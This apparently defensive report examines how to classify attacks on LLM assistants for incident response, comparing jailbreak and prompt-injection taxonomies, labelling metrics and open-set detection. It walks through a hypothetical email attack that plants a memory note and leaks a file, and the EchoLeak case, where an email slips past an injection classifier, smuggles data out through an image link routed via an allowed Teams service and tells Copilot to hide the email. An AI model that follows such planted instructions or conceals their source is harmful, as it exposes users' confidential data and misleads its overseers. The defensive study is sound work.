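In the detection test, GPT-5 read only the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". It recognised 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its prompt. With the taxonomy, it recognised 13 attacks it had otherwise missed, but missed two it had otherwise recognised. If the taxonomy had no effect, a split this uneven or more so would happen less than 1% of the time.

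However, the test contained no harmless conversations, so a program that called every conversation an attack would have scored 100%. A long list of attack techniques may just have made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation an attack. Giarrusso and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary. Repeating them with ordinary conversations included would show whether the taxonomy also causes more false alarms.

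In the classification test, GPT-5 read everything except the model's final reply and had to identify the successful techniques, meaning those likely to make the model comply in that reply. The table shows its average recall.

| Level of the taxonomy | Without the taxonomy | With the taxonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (seven families) | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Second | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.17 | 0.23 |

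A recall of 0.26 is very low for seven families. The most common family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, accounts for 105 of the 311 family labels on the 185 successful attacks, so a program that assigned that family to every attack would find 34% of the labels. The comparison is rough, because the 91 test conversations may have a different mix of families and Giarrusso and colleagues may have averaged recall differently. It still suggests that GPT-5's labels would have been little use for choosing a response.

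Even the small improvement may come partly from vocabulary. Without the taxonomy, GPT-5 described techniques in its own words, and the researchers matched each description to the closest category. With the taxonomy, it could use the category names directly.

Giarrusso and colleagues chose recall because missing an attack is worse than blocking a harmless prompt. That's reasonable for a filter that only blocks or allows, but less convincing for a system that picks a playbook. Precision would matter there too, because a wrong label can lead the system to restore the wrong component or lock out the victim.

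### Why the two results differ so much

GPT-5 had a recall of 0.26 when assigning inputs to seven families, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a recall of at least 0.92 for each of six classes. Part of the difference may come from the newer model, but the tasks were also very different.

| | GPT-5 test | Claude Opus 5.5 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | Conversations of about three messages, mostly in Italian | Single attack templates, mostly in English |
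| Question | Which techniques worked? | Which techniques are present? |
| Answer | Free text, or guided by a taxonomy | A closed list, with quoted evidence |
| Measure | Average recall | Micro-F1, precision and recall |

The question the labeller is asked may affect accuracy most. A labeller can see that a message claims authority, but the text alone may not show whether that claim persuaded the model. The scoring could add to the difficulty. Giarrusso and colleagues describe their hand labels as the techniques that a conversation contains. If they scored GPT-5 against all of those labels, it would have lost marks for correctly leaving out a technique that had no effect.

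Conversations are also harder to label because the technique may not appear in any one message. One of the families covers attacks that begin with innocent questions and gradually become more harmful, so no single sentence shows the technique well enough to quote. By contrast, Damianakis and Psounis designed their classes so that an annotator can apply them to the text without guessing what the attacker wanted.

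Nobody has yet run one model on both sets of data to separate these explanations. Until someone does, the higher figures are best taken as evidence that a current model can follow a good set of definitions when the attack is short and already isolated. The incident responder's task falls between the two datasets, because the email assistant's log contains a single malicious message, like the templates, and a sequence of events, like the conversations. For containment, at least, the responder doesn't have to work out which phrase made the attack work.

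### Who decides the right label?

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the software's labels with reference labels, called the ground truth. For attack types, the reference labels are usually a person's judgement.

Damianakis, who labelled the 300 templates, is also an author of the taxonomy. The close match between his labels and the model's shows that the model applied the written definitions much as he did. It doesn't show that another analyst would interpret them the same way, and Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that they couldn't measure this with only one annotator.

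When several people label the same records, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance can make a large difference. Damianakis and the model agreed about instruction manipulation on 299 of the 300 templates, yet κ is only 0.92. Both assigned that class to about 98% of the templates, so they would have agreed on roughly 96% by chance. That leaves only about 4% for agreement beyond chance, so a single disagreement lowers κ noticeably.

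Labeling attacks by hand is slow and expensive, so some researchers use software to produce the reference labels. Hawkins and colleagues used their type classifiers to label the remaining jailbreaks, then used those labels to test detection of unfamiliar types. Any classifier errors would have put some jailbreaks in the wrong group.

Another approach is to have several models vote on the type. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models to sort 125 harmful requests into 14 categories by the attacker's goal, such as phishing or malware, and gave each request the label chosen most often. They then rewrote every request with each of 912 jailbreak strategies, producing 114,000 prompts, and gave each prompt the label of its original request.

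Inheriting the label makes some sense here, because a rewrite is supposed to keep the attacker's goal. But the labels then come from only 125 separate judgements, and one wrong judgement puts 912 prompts in the wrong category. In most categories the winning label got three to five of the six votes, and three isn't a majority. For data exfiltration, denial of service and phishing, it got between one and six.

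Voting works best when the labellers make different mistakes. If five labellers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Five copies of the same labeller would still be right only 70% of the time. Of the six models that Hossain and colleagues used, two share a Llama base model and two more belong to the Mistral family, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

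A vote among models also can't reveal a badly chosen category or example. Several of the sample requests that Hossain and colleagues print as harmful ask for defensive advice, such as how to protect a Linux system against privilege escalation. They may have softened the wording for publication. If the models saw the printed wording, they could all agree on "privilege escalation" even though the person asking wasn't attacking anything.

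*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) deals with agents' failures, not attacks. Its method generates a taxonomy automatically and has four language models apply it to sample records. If their average agreement (κ) is below 0.75, the software merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again. Passing this test shows only that the models can apply the categories consistently, and the paper separately checks whether the labels are correct against human experts.

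Incident responders have an advantage over these researchers because an investigation can establish whether some labels are correct. Responders can check the assistant's memory for a planted note, and the access logs may show whether a stolen key was used. A company could save those findings and use them to test its classifier. They would accumulate slowly, but would cover the attack's route and the component it hit.

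### Identifying the algorithm behind an altered image

Ground truth was easier to establish in research on altered images because the researchers generated the attacks themselves and knew which algorithm had made each one. They wanted to know whether they could identify which algorithm was used from the perturbation, the small change the algorithm adds to an image.

In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on altered versions of two standard sets of small images. The classifiers could often distinguish attacks by their algorithm, their settings, and the model the attacker had used to create them.

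Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Adversarial Attacks with Fingerprints from Adversarial Examples*, sorted perturbations into 17 classes, each a combination of an algorithm and its strength setting. A neural network identified the class with 99.4% accuracy when given the exact perturbation. A defender normally can't compute the exact perturbation, because that requires the clean original as well as the altered image. When the researchers instead estimated the perturbation by compressing the altered image as a JPEG and taking the difference between the two versions, accuracy fell to about 85%.

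Later, in 2023, researchers also tried to infer properties of the model the attacker used, such as its architecture. This could help an investigator link several attacks to one source. It's less clear that it would help with containment, since two attack algorithms can make a system misread a stop sign in the same way, and the immediate response to both would be the same.

Recent taxonomies of text attacks mostly do not classify an attack by the algorithm that generated it. Damianakis and Psounis treat the algorithm as a search method and classify a machine-generated string by its form, usually as obfuscation. Their taxonomy also excludes altered images that contain no readable instruction. Giarrusso and colleagues, however, keep a separate category for automatically discovered triggers, which succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations, the highest rate of any category in their study.

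## What type should an attack get when it combines techniques?

The email case doesn't fit under one label, because the assistant both leaks a file and saves a false contact. How much a single label leaves out across all attacks depends on how often they combine techniques and which label the system keeps.

### How often attacks combine techniques

Damianakis and Psounis arrived at the six classes of PIAtlas by asking what an attacker can change in a message while still requesting the same thing. They describe a model as making six decisions about an instruction: how to read the text, what source to attribute it to, how to rank it against other instructions, how to weigh the reasons for complying, how to judge the request in its situation, and what form the reply should take. This description simplifies how models behave and doesn't explain how engineers build them. Each decision depends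 on a different part of the text, and each class covers the ways of changing one part.

| Class | Part of the text that the attacker changes | In the email case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The command to send the file |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The format of a system notice |
| Obfuscation | How easily a person or filter can read the text | The encoded part |
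| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The claim of urgency |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role in which the model acts | None |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | None |

Annotators assign classes to pieces of text, not whole attacks. A piece is the shortest stretch of words that changes one part, so the urgency claim gets one class and the fake notice format gets another. If two definitions seem to fit the same piece, the annotator asks which part the words change. Only obfuscation can share a piece with another class, because it rewrites words that already serve another purpose. For example, the encoded half of the email's command is both obfuscation and instruction manipulation. The whole message receives every class found in its pieces.

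Most of the attacks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled this way combine classes. Among the 4,663 templates from public benchmarks, the median template has two classes and three techniques. Only 38.3% of the templates have a single class, about 77% have one or two, and none has more than five. Some classes almost never appear alone. Obfuscation is the only class in 4 of the 252 templates that use it, and output coercion is the only class in 3 of 391.

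The true share of single-class attacks is probably even lower than 38.3%. The published percentages imply that about 1,200 of the 1,786 single-class templates come from one benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which repeats the same 400 tool names in a few wrappers. Without that benchmark, the share falls to about 22%. Attackers seem to combine more classes when they face a working defence. Entries to the LLMail-Inject competition, whose contestants could adjust their emails after seeing them fail, average about 3.3 classes each, compared with 1.9 for the benchmark templates. The email case has four classes, so it looks more like a competition entry than a benchmark template.

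Jailbreaks show the same pattern. Most of the 1,364 conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected have several technique labels, and the average conversation uses techniques from about 1.7 of their seven families. The most successful pair was prefix injection, which often dictates how the reply must begin, and objective juxtaposition, which sets a harmful goal beside a legitimate one. The pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), compared with 13.6% of all conversations.

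These results don't establish that combining techniques makes an attack stronger. With only 20 conversations, the pair's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. One technique used alone, which spreads a request over several increasingly harmful messages, succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations. Successful and unsuccessful conversations both drew on an average of 1.7 families. The ranking also depends on one easy task, getting around an arbitrary restriction, at which participants succeeded 48% of the time. When Giarrusso and colleagues leave that task out, the best combination is a well-known role-play prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations.

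### What a single label leaves out

A classifier that assigns one class per attack can be completely right only about attacks that have one class. It can therefore classify at most 38.3% of the benchmark templates completely correctly.

A program that always answers "instruction manipulation" can almost reach that ceiling without reading the text. Nearly every injection contains a command, so 99.2% of the templates include that class, and the program would name a correct class for all of them. It would also give the complete set of classes for at least 37.5% of the templates, since at most 0.8% can have some other class alone.

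This answer is nearly always correct and useless to a responder, who would get the same label for almost every attack. Information theory offers a way to measure the problem. If a label applies to a share *p* of attacks, learning whether it applies to a particular one provides on average

h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, when the label applies to half of the attacks. Instruction manipulation provides 0.07 bits. Structural spoofing, which appears in 35.3% of the templates, provides 0.94. The broad label "prompt injection" would have the same weakness in a service where nearly every detected attack is an injection.

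### Types that compete and types that don't

A classifier's arithmetic can force it to choose one attack type even when the evidence supports two. Suppose a classifier reads the log of the email session and scores prompt injection at 2.0, memory poisoning at 1.8 and model extraction at −1.0, where a higher score means stronger evidence. Software then usually uses one of two functions to convert the scores into numbers between 0 and 1.

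*Softmax* makes the types compete for a total of 1. For a type with score *z*ᵢ, it gives

softmax(*z*ᵢ) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the types. The *sigmoid* function judges each type separately:

σ(*z*ᵢ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ᵢ)).

| Type | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Memory poisoning | 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
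| Model extraction | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

If the software accepts every type above 0.5, the sigmoid version reports both injection and memory poisoning. The softmax version reports only injection, so nobody looks for the planted note.

Softmax also makes the classification of a combined attack look uncertain. If the score for memory poisoning were −1.0 instead of 1.8, prompt injection would get a probability of 0.91. Good evidence of memory poisoning lowers that to 0.54, even though the evidence of injection hasn't changed. A team that sends low-confidence cases to an analyst would therefore send many attacks whose types are clear.

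To solve this, the team has to train the classifier to make separate yes-or-no decisions, as Hawkins and colleagues did with one model per type. Replacing softmax with the sigmoid after training isn't enough, because training with softmax determines only the differences between scores, and the sigmoid depends on their actual values. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves the softmax results unchanged but raises every sigmoid result. Softmax is still the better choice when the options exclude each other, as when deciding whether a piece of text came from the user or from a retrieved document.

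A classifier that can assign several labels can be partly right. The email has four classes: instruction manipulation, structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering. If the classifier returns instruction manipulation, structural spoofing and scenario framing, the first two labels are correct, the third is wrong, and obfuscation and social engineering are missing.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
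| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | The two sets differ | 0 |
| Jaccard index (shared labels out of all labels in either set) | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| Share of the six yes-or-no decisions that are right | 3/6 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 4/7 | 0.57 |

Exact match scores this answer the same as a completely wrong one. Counting yes-or-no decisions is too generous when most labels don't apply. On the benchmark templates, which average 1.9 classes out of six, a classifier that assigned no labels would get 68% of those decisions right. The Jaccard index and the harmonic mean avoid both problems, but they count every missed label equally. A company could give more weight to labels that would leave harm in place if missed, such as memory poisoning.

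### Choosing one type

Sometimes a system allows only one label per attack, because a form has a single field or a program can start only one playbook. An analyst could then pick the type that seems to matter most.

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule of this kind. It sorts jailbreak techniques by the level of language the attacker exploits, from spelling and encoding, through particular words and sentence structure, to meaning and context. The paper accepts that one attack may combine techniques. Almost any attack could belong under "meaning", since even an encoded command works only if the model understands it, so the paper reserves that category for attacks in which meaning plays the most important role.

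Choosing a dominant type works well if the other parts of the attack hardly matter. In one 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the attacker put a plain instruction in a source code comment. Damianakis and Psounis find only instruction manipulation in the basic version, so using one construction label loses no information.

In the email case, two competent analysts could disagree. One might choose indirect injection because nothing else would have happened without it, while the other might choose memory poisoning because the note can still do harm. They disagree about what "matters most" means, so reading the message more carefully wouldn't settle it. They could test which parts of the text made the attack work by removing one part at a time and rerunning the attack, but models don't respond the same way every time, and responders can't delay containment to run the test.

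With an *order of precedence*, analysts don't have to judge importance during an incident. The organisation ranks the types in advance, and each attack gets the highest-ranked type that applies. Analysts who agree on which types are present will then assign the same label. The organisation can also put types that are harmful to overlook at the top. If memory poisoning comes first, the email incident triggers the playbook that finds the note.

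The drawback is that the records undercount types near the bottom of the list. In the PIAtlas benchmark, annotators test for obfuscation first, then structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing, social engineering and instruction manipulation, and they record every class they find. If they stopped at the first match, instruction manipulation would fall from 99.2% of the templates to at most 38.3%. Social engineering would lose the 482 templates that also use scenario framing, about a third of its total. A company that used such counts to decide which filters to improve might conclude that social engineering was much rarer than it is.

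Stopping at the first match would also label the email "obfuscation". That label would help someone repair a filter but not someone trying to contain the damage, so a matching order designed for one of these decisions can work poorly for the other.

### Keeping several types

Responders can instead record every type that applies. This is the only way to classify most of the benchmark templates fully correctly, and each label can add a response step that the others would not. It suits attacks like the email case, where "indirect injection" points responders to the message in the mailbox and "memory poisoning" points them to the note.

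Assigning more labels also creates more chances for error. If a classifier made each of six yes-or-no decisions correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only 83% of the time. An unnecessary label can trigger an unnecessary action, and running several playbooks at once creates other problems.

Six classes can form 63 combinations of one or more labels, so writing a playbook for each would be impractical. A few pairs account for much of the overlap in the benchmark. Instruction manipulation appears with structural spoofing in 1,633 templates and with social engineering in 1,360. Pairs without instruction manipulation are much rarer, and the most common is social engineering with scenario framing. A team could write special instructions for the few combinations it sees often and handle the rest one label at a time.

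A *hierarchy* helps with a different problem, when the software can identify an attack's general type but not its exact one. The jailbreak taxonomy of Giarrusso and colleagues has three levels. "Virtual AI", in which the model plays an unrestricted AI, is a kind of role-play, which belongs to the family of impersonation and fictional scenarios. If a classifier can't tell whether a prompt describes an unrestricted AI or a human criminal, it can label the prompt "role-play" and still be right. The missing detail matters little if both would get the same response.

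Moving up to a broader category doesn't help when an attack combines techniques from different branches. The narrowest category that contains both indirect injection and memory poisoning might be "attack", which adds nothing to what the responder already knows. A single technique can also fit more than one branch. Giarrusso and colleagues classify instructions hidden in code or data as obfuscation, but note that this technique often also works by overloading the model's attention. Broader labels aren't necessarily easy to assign either. In their test, GPT-5's recall was only slightly higher for the broad families than for the narrower techniques.

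Many apparent conflicts between types go away if each label describes a different aspect of the attack. Rao and colleagues label technique and intent independently, because attackers can use the same technique for different ends and different techniques for the same end. Their three broad intents are leaking information, producing content that the system shouldn't produce, and making the system perform worse. An encoded request for the system prompt would therefore get "orthographic" as its technique label and "leaking information" as its intent label.

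Rao and colleagues also distinguish what an attacker intended from what happened. An attack meant to extract a system prompt might instead make the model stop answering. Its intent is then information leakage, and its effect is a loss of performance. A responder who saw only the intent might investigate a leak that never occurred while users still had no service.

Separate axes also keep the rules for automated response manageable. Seven axes with five possible values each would give 78,125 combinations but only 35 values, and a team can attach a response step to each value.

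Separate axes don't remove the need for multiple labels. The email has four construction classes, and the attack affected two components, the memory and the mail tool. Filling in every axis also takes more work, and software has to infer some of them, such as the goal. A list of values doesn't show the order of events, so an analyst can't tell from it whether a planted note caused a theft or came after it.

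### Treating the attack as a sequence

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues preserve that order in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). They argue that many attacks labelled "prompt injection" now behave like malware, and propose the name "promptware" for prompts designed to work this way. Injection is only the first of seven stages in their scheme.

| Stage | What the attacker achieves | In the email case |
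| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial access | Gets text into the model's input | The email enters the assistant's input |
| Privilege escalation | Gets past a restriction on what the model will do | Probably none, since sending files is a normal task |
| Reconnaissance | Has the model find out what files and tools are available | No sign of it |
| Persistence | Makes the instructions survive into later sessions | The note stays in memory and the email stays in the mailbox |
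| Command and control | Sends new instructions through a lasting connection | None |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other agents, users or applications | None |
| Actions on objective | Does the intended harm | The file goes to an outside address |

The persistence stage is especially useful here because Brodt and colleagues divide it into two kinds. A malicious document or email stays harmless until the system retrieves it again, while a note in the assistant's long-term memory can affect every later session without anyone searching for it. The email case has both, so a responder following this scheme would have reason to remove the message as well as the note.

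A stage label can also help the team decide what to look for next. If the first alarm concerns an outgoing file, the team can trace it back to the message that caused it, then check for a planted note or further messages sent from the worker's account. For an attack that ends within one reply, this search would add work and probably find nothing.

Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. Their table lists 13 with four stages and 9 with five, for a total of 22 with at least four, although their abstract gives the number as at least 21. None had more than five. They report that the number of stages has increased over time, from two or three in 2023 to four or more in 15 of the 21 cases from 2025 and early 2026. But they chose prominent cases, and elaborate demonstrations may attract more attention, so these figures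 don't show how many stages a typical attack has.

Some stages distinguish between attacks much better than others. All 36 cases include initial access and actions on objective, and 33 include privilege escalation, so a responder learns little from those labels. About half include persistence, and 11 include lateral movement. These two stages also most affect how widely a team has to search.

Brodt and colleagues write that attackers may skip or merge stages, or carry out several at once, and they present the chain as an aid to thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". An analyst can work with that, but software needs a definite rule. A missing stage is also hard to interpret, because the attacker may have skipped it or the logs may not have captured it.

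The advice for the stages is mostly about prevention. Brodt and colleagues compare 21 kinds of defence and classify only three as ways to reduce the damage after a successful attack: resetting memory, detecting prompts that copy themselves, and planting decoy data that reveals a theft. The others may help a company prepare for future incidents, but a responder would still need playbooks for handling the current one.

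### The email case under each approach

The table applies each approach to the same attack. The "Hierarchy" entry assumes a tree that first separates prompt injection from memory poisoning, as CoSAI's playbooks do.

| Approach | Label | What a responder might miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominant type | Indirect injection or memory poisoning, depending on the analyst | The note, or the message that planted it |
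| Precedence, in the order of PIAtlas's tests | Obfuscation | Both the leaked file and the note |
| Precedence, with lasting harm first | Memory poisoning | The message and the leaked file |
| Several labels | Indirect injection, memory poisoning and data theft | Which event caused which |
| Hierarchy | Prompt injection, then indirect injection | The note, which belongs to another branch |
| Separate axes | Goal: data theft. Route: email. Construction: four classes. Components: memory and mail tool. Consequence: leaked file | The order of events |
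| Stages | Initial access, persistence, actions on objective | How the text got past the filter |

Separate axes look like the best basis for automated response, provided that each axis can hold several values and the log records the time of each event. The other approaches can build on them. Software can apply an order of precedence to a full record to get a single type for a monthly report, but it can't recover the full record from that type. This recommendation rests on reasoning about the response steps, and none of the four works behind these approaches tests whether one way of labelling leads to faster or more complete containment than another.

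### EchoLeak: one attack under three schemes

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a real attack that resembles the email case. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it from public reports without repeating the attack. Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers, so no response team has had to classify a live case.

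The attack starts with an email to an employee whose company uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. The email is worded to get past the classifier that detects prompt injections. When the employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own documents. It follows the email's instructions and writes confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The filter that should remove outside links misses this one, and the employee's software automatically tries to load the image. Another safeguard blocks images from unfamiliar sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the safeguard allows. The request carries the confidential information out without the employee clicking anything. The email also tells Copilot not to mention the email, which makes the source harder to trace.

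Three groups of researchers have labelled this attack differently.

| Scheme | Labels for EchoLeak |
| --- | --- |
| PIAtlas, by Damianakis and Psounis | Instruction manipulation, social engineering |
| OWASP's 2023 list, applied by Reddy and Gujral | Prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure, overreliance |
| Kill chain, by Brodt and colleagues | Initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, actions on objective |

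The PIAtlas labels cover only the wording of the email. The social engineering label refers to "compliance", the reason the attacker gave for not mentioning the email.

Reddy and Gujral assign OWASP categories to each of six steps in the attack. These categories are closer to what a repair team needs, because "insecure output handling" draws attention to the links and images in Copilot's answers. The last category, overreliance, fits less well. They assign it to the instruction not to mention the email, but the employee's problem was a missing warning rather than too much trust in an answer.

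In the kill chain, persistence is a useful label for EchoLeak because the email remains in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again. The label "privilege escalation" could mislead a responder who sees only that name into searching the email for a jailbreak that isn't there. Brodt and colleagues equate that stage with jailbreaking, but for EchoLeak they apply it to the automatic mixing of the email with internal data.

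Like EchoLeak, the other disclosed incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined needed few construction classes. None of the 13 needed more than three, and the average was just under two. Instruction manipulation appeared in all of them and structural spoofing in five, while no other class appeared in more than two. An attack on Slack AI, for example, combined an instruction with a fake error message. The sample is small and mainly involves systems connected to tools, but it suggests that the four-class email case is more elaborate than most publicly known attacks.

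Damianakis and Psounis count leaks through image links among the delivery tricks that decided many of these incidents. But they define delivery as how text reaches the model, and an image link is how data gets out. That route probably deserves its own label, because it can be the first thing to block. Reddy and Gujral expect that strict limits on the sites an answer can contact would have prevented EchoLeak's automatic leak. They don't expect the same of separating trusted from untrusted text, which addresses earlier steps. They ran no experiments, so these are predictions.

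If someone had used EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it, deleting the email would have stopped that copy of the attack, and a better filter might have caught others with similar wording. Preventing images from loading automatically in Copilot's answers would have stopped the automatic leak whatever the next email said, although an employee could still have leaked data by clicking a link.

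## What happens when an attack fits no known type?

A closed classifier must assign every input to one of the types it was trained on, so it labels a new kind of attack as a known one. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this as a basic limit of traditional classification.

Softmax can give an attack type a high probability even when the classifier finds almost no evidence for it. Suppose the classifier scores prompt injection at −3, memory poisoning at −4 and model extraction at −5. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as it would for scores of 3, 2 and 1. The software then starts the prompt injection playbook.

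*Open-set classification* lets a classifier label an attack "none of the known types". A good open-set classifier has to sort familiar attacks correctly and give unfamiliar ones this label.

### A new attack may still be an old type

An existing label can still be right for a new attack. In conventional security, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) finds that most such attacks go on to follow familiar patterns, so a playbook for a known technique may still work well.

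Most new attacks on language models also seem to fit existing categories. Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy, down from a peak of 27% in late 2023. They call this an apparent rate because it depends partly on how well their software extracted attacks from the papers.

An attack can also be new on one axis and familiar on all the others. If the sender in the email case had invented an encoding, the classifier might have no label for the attack's construction, but the logs would still show that the text came from the mailbox and that the assistant then wrote to its memory.

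### Three ways to answer "none of these"

The simplest method is a *score threshold*. The software rejects an input if its highest probability falls below, say, 0.6. With softmax, that would reject the email session, whose top probability was only 0.54, and accept the unfamiliar attack above, which got 0.67. The *energy score* avoids this by using the sizes of the scores:

*E* = −log Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ).

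Higher energy means a less familiar input. The unfamiliar attack scores about 2.6 and the email session about −2.6.

A second method measures *disagreement* among predictions. The software runs several models, or one model several times with random parts switched off, and rejects inputs on which the predictions vary a lot. But models with similar training may all make the same confident mistake.

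The third method measures *distance* from known examples. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the known examples spread:

*d*(*x*, *c*) = √[ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*) ].

Here *f*(*x*) is the embedding of the input, *μ* is the average embedding of class *c*, and the matrix Σ describes how much the examples vary in each direction. A difference between *f*(*x*) and *μ* adds more to the distance in directions where known examples vary little. The software flags an input if its distance to the nearest class exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data.

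Suppose, unrealistically, that an embedding has only two numbers. Known injections centre on (2, 0) and known jailbreaks on (−2, 0). For both types, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 0.5, and the two vary independently. The distance is then

√[ (gap in the first number / 1)² + (gap in the second number / 0.5)² ].

If the examples follow a bell-shaped distribution, the 99th percentile is about 3. The closed classifier in the table assumes the same distribution and treats the two types as equally common.

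| Input | Embedding | Distance to injections | Distance to jailbreaks | Closed classifier | With a threshold of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary injection | (2.5, 0.5) | 1.1 | 4.6 | Injection, over 99.9% | Injection |
| New attack, unlike either type | (3, 4) | 8.1 | 9.4 | Injection, over 99.9% | None of these |
| New attack, similar to an injection | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 4.5 | Injection, over 99.9% | Injection |

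The closed classifier assigns almost total confidence to its label for all three inputs because it only compares the two types with each other. The distance rule catches the second input but not the third. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports that failures like the one on the third input are widespread among methods that rely on a single threshold, and that a stronger encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, can make them worse.

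### A test on ten kinds of jailbreak

Yang and colleagues became interested in this problem while working with Transurban, a toll-road company with an LLM-based customer assistant. They first tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter, on 100 harmful requests in plain English. It blocked 72%. When they rewrote the same requests using three jailbreak techniques, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

They then built a small filter and compared four ways of recognising unfamiliar prompts: energy, Mahalanobis distance, disagreement, and a likelihood ratio, which compares a prompt's probability under the model with its probability under a background model. The test set had 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 for each of ten techniques, and 954 ordinary prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Mahalanobis distance did best, with a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 95.5%.

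Those figures imply that the filter wrongly flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. That's more than the 1% one might expect from a threshold at the 99th percentile, probably because the averages were computed from the training examples, which therefore lie closer to them than new prompts do.

The test was also easier than a real deployment. The filter's training data included 17,176 existing jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, so the ten techniques may not have been entirely new to it. The ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, whereas some jailbreak techniques wrap a request in a long template, so the filter may have learned partly to recognise length. If so, it could flag many harmless emails. Its two known classes were "safe" and "unsafe", so a flag meant only that a prompt resembled neither.

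Research on other kinds of data gives mixed support for using distance to detect unknown types. On encrypted network traffic, *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) finds that distance clearly beats a softmax threshold at detecting unknown applications. But it also reports that training a classifier to separate known classes spreads them over more of the embedding space, which makes an unknown input more likely to land near one of them. Improving a classifier on known attacks could therefore make it worse at detecting new ones.

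Distance can also fail completely to separate unknown types from known ones. In the malware study *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD* (2026), a distance threshold chosen on known families rejected 5.07% of samples from those families but only 4.48% of samples from unknown ones.

An average over several attacks can hide such a failure. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detectors on models that read both images and text. One detector had an average AUROC of 0.73 over five attacks. It scored a perfect 1.0 on one attack but 0.056 on another, where it nearly always ranked the attack inputs as less suspicious than harmless ones.

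### Leaving one type out of training

To simulate new attacks, Hawkins and colleagues removed all the jailbreaks labelled with one type, trained their BERT detector on the rest, and tested whether it still recognised the missing type as a jailbreak. They repeated this for each of the five types with enough examples.

| Type left out | Share still detected | Related types left in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
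| Superior model | 100% | Sudo mode, simulated jailbreaking |
| Sudo mode | 100% | Superior model, simulated jailbreaking |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% | Superior model, sudo mode |
| Character role-play | 96% | Four smaller types that also involve pretending |
| Ethical appeal | 92% | None |

These are good results, but most of the missing types weren't very new. Hawkins and colleagues classify superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking as privilege escalation, and they give superior model and simulated jailbreaking the same description. Ethical appeal is the only type not closely related to another, and the detector missed it most often. Results from one moderately unusual type are little evidence of how the detector would handle a radically new attack.

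Errors in the machine-made labels may also have helped the detector. Any role-play prompts that the type classifiers missed would have stayed in the training data, so the detector would have trained on examples of a type it was not supposed to have seen.

A harder test is to leave out a whole dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, using classifiers trained on the internal activations of four LLMs. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets before splitting them, overstated the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, partly because the classifiers learned quirks of each dataset. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Hawkins and colleagues left out attack types but not sources, so their detector could still use any vocabulary shared by the jailbreaks in a collection.

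Detecting a new attack also doesn't identify its type. The detector labeled inputs only as "jailbreak" or "not a jailbreak". The separate type classifiers could in principle all return "no" for a new type, which would amount to "none of these", but the experiment didn't measure how often they would.

### How a live defence changes the mix of attacks

Attackers adapt to the classifiers they face. The LLMail-Inject competition gives some idea of how much they adapt, because its defences included prompt classifiers and an LLM judge. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,000 templates from the competition with 4,663 from curated benchmarks.

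| Class | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
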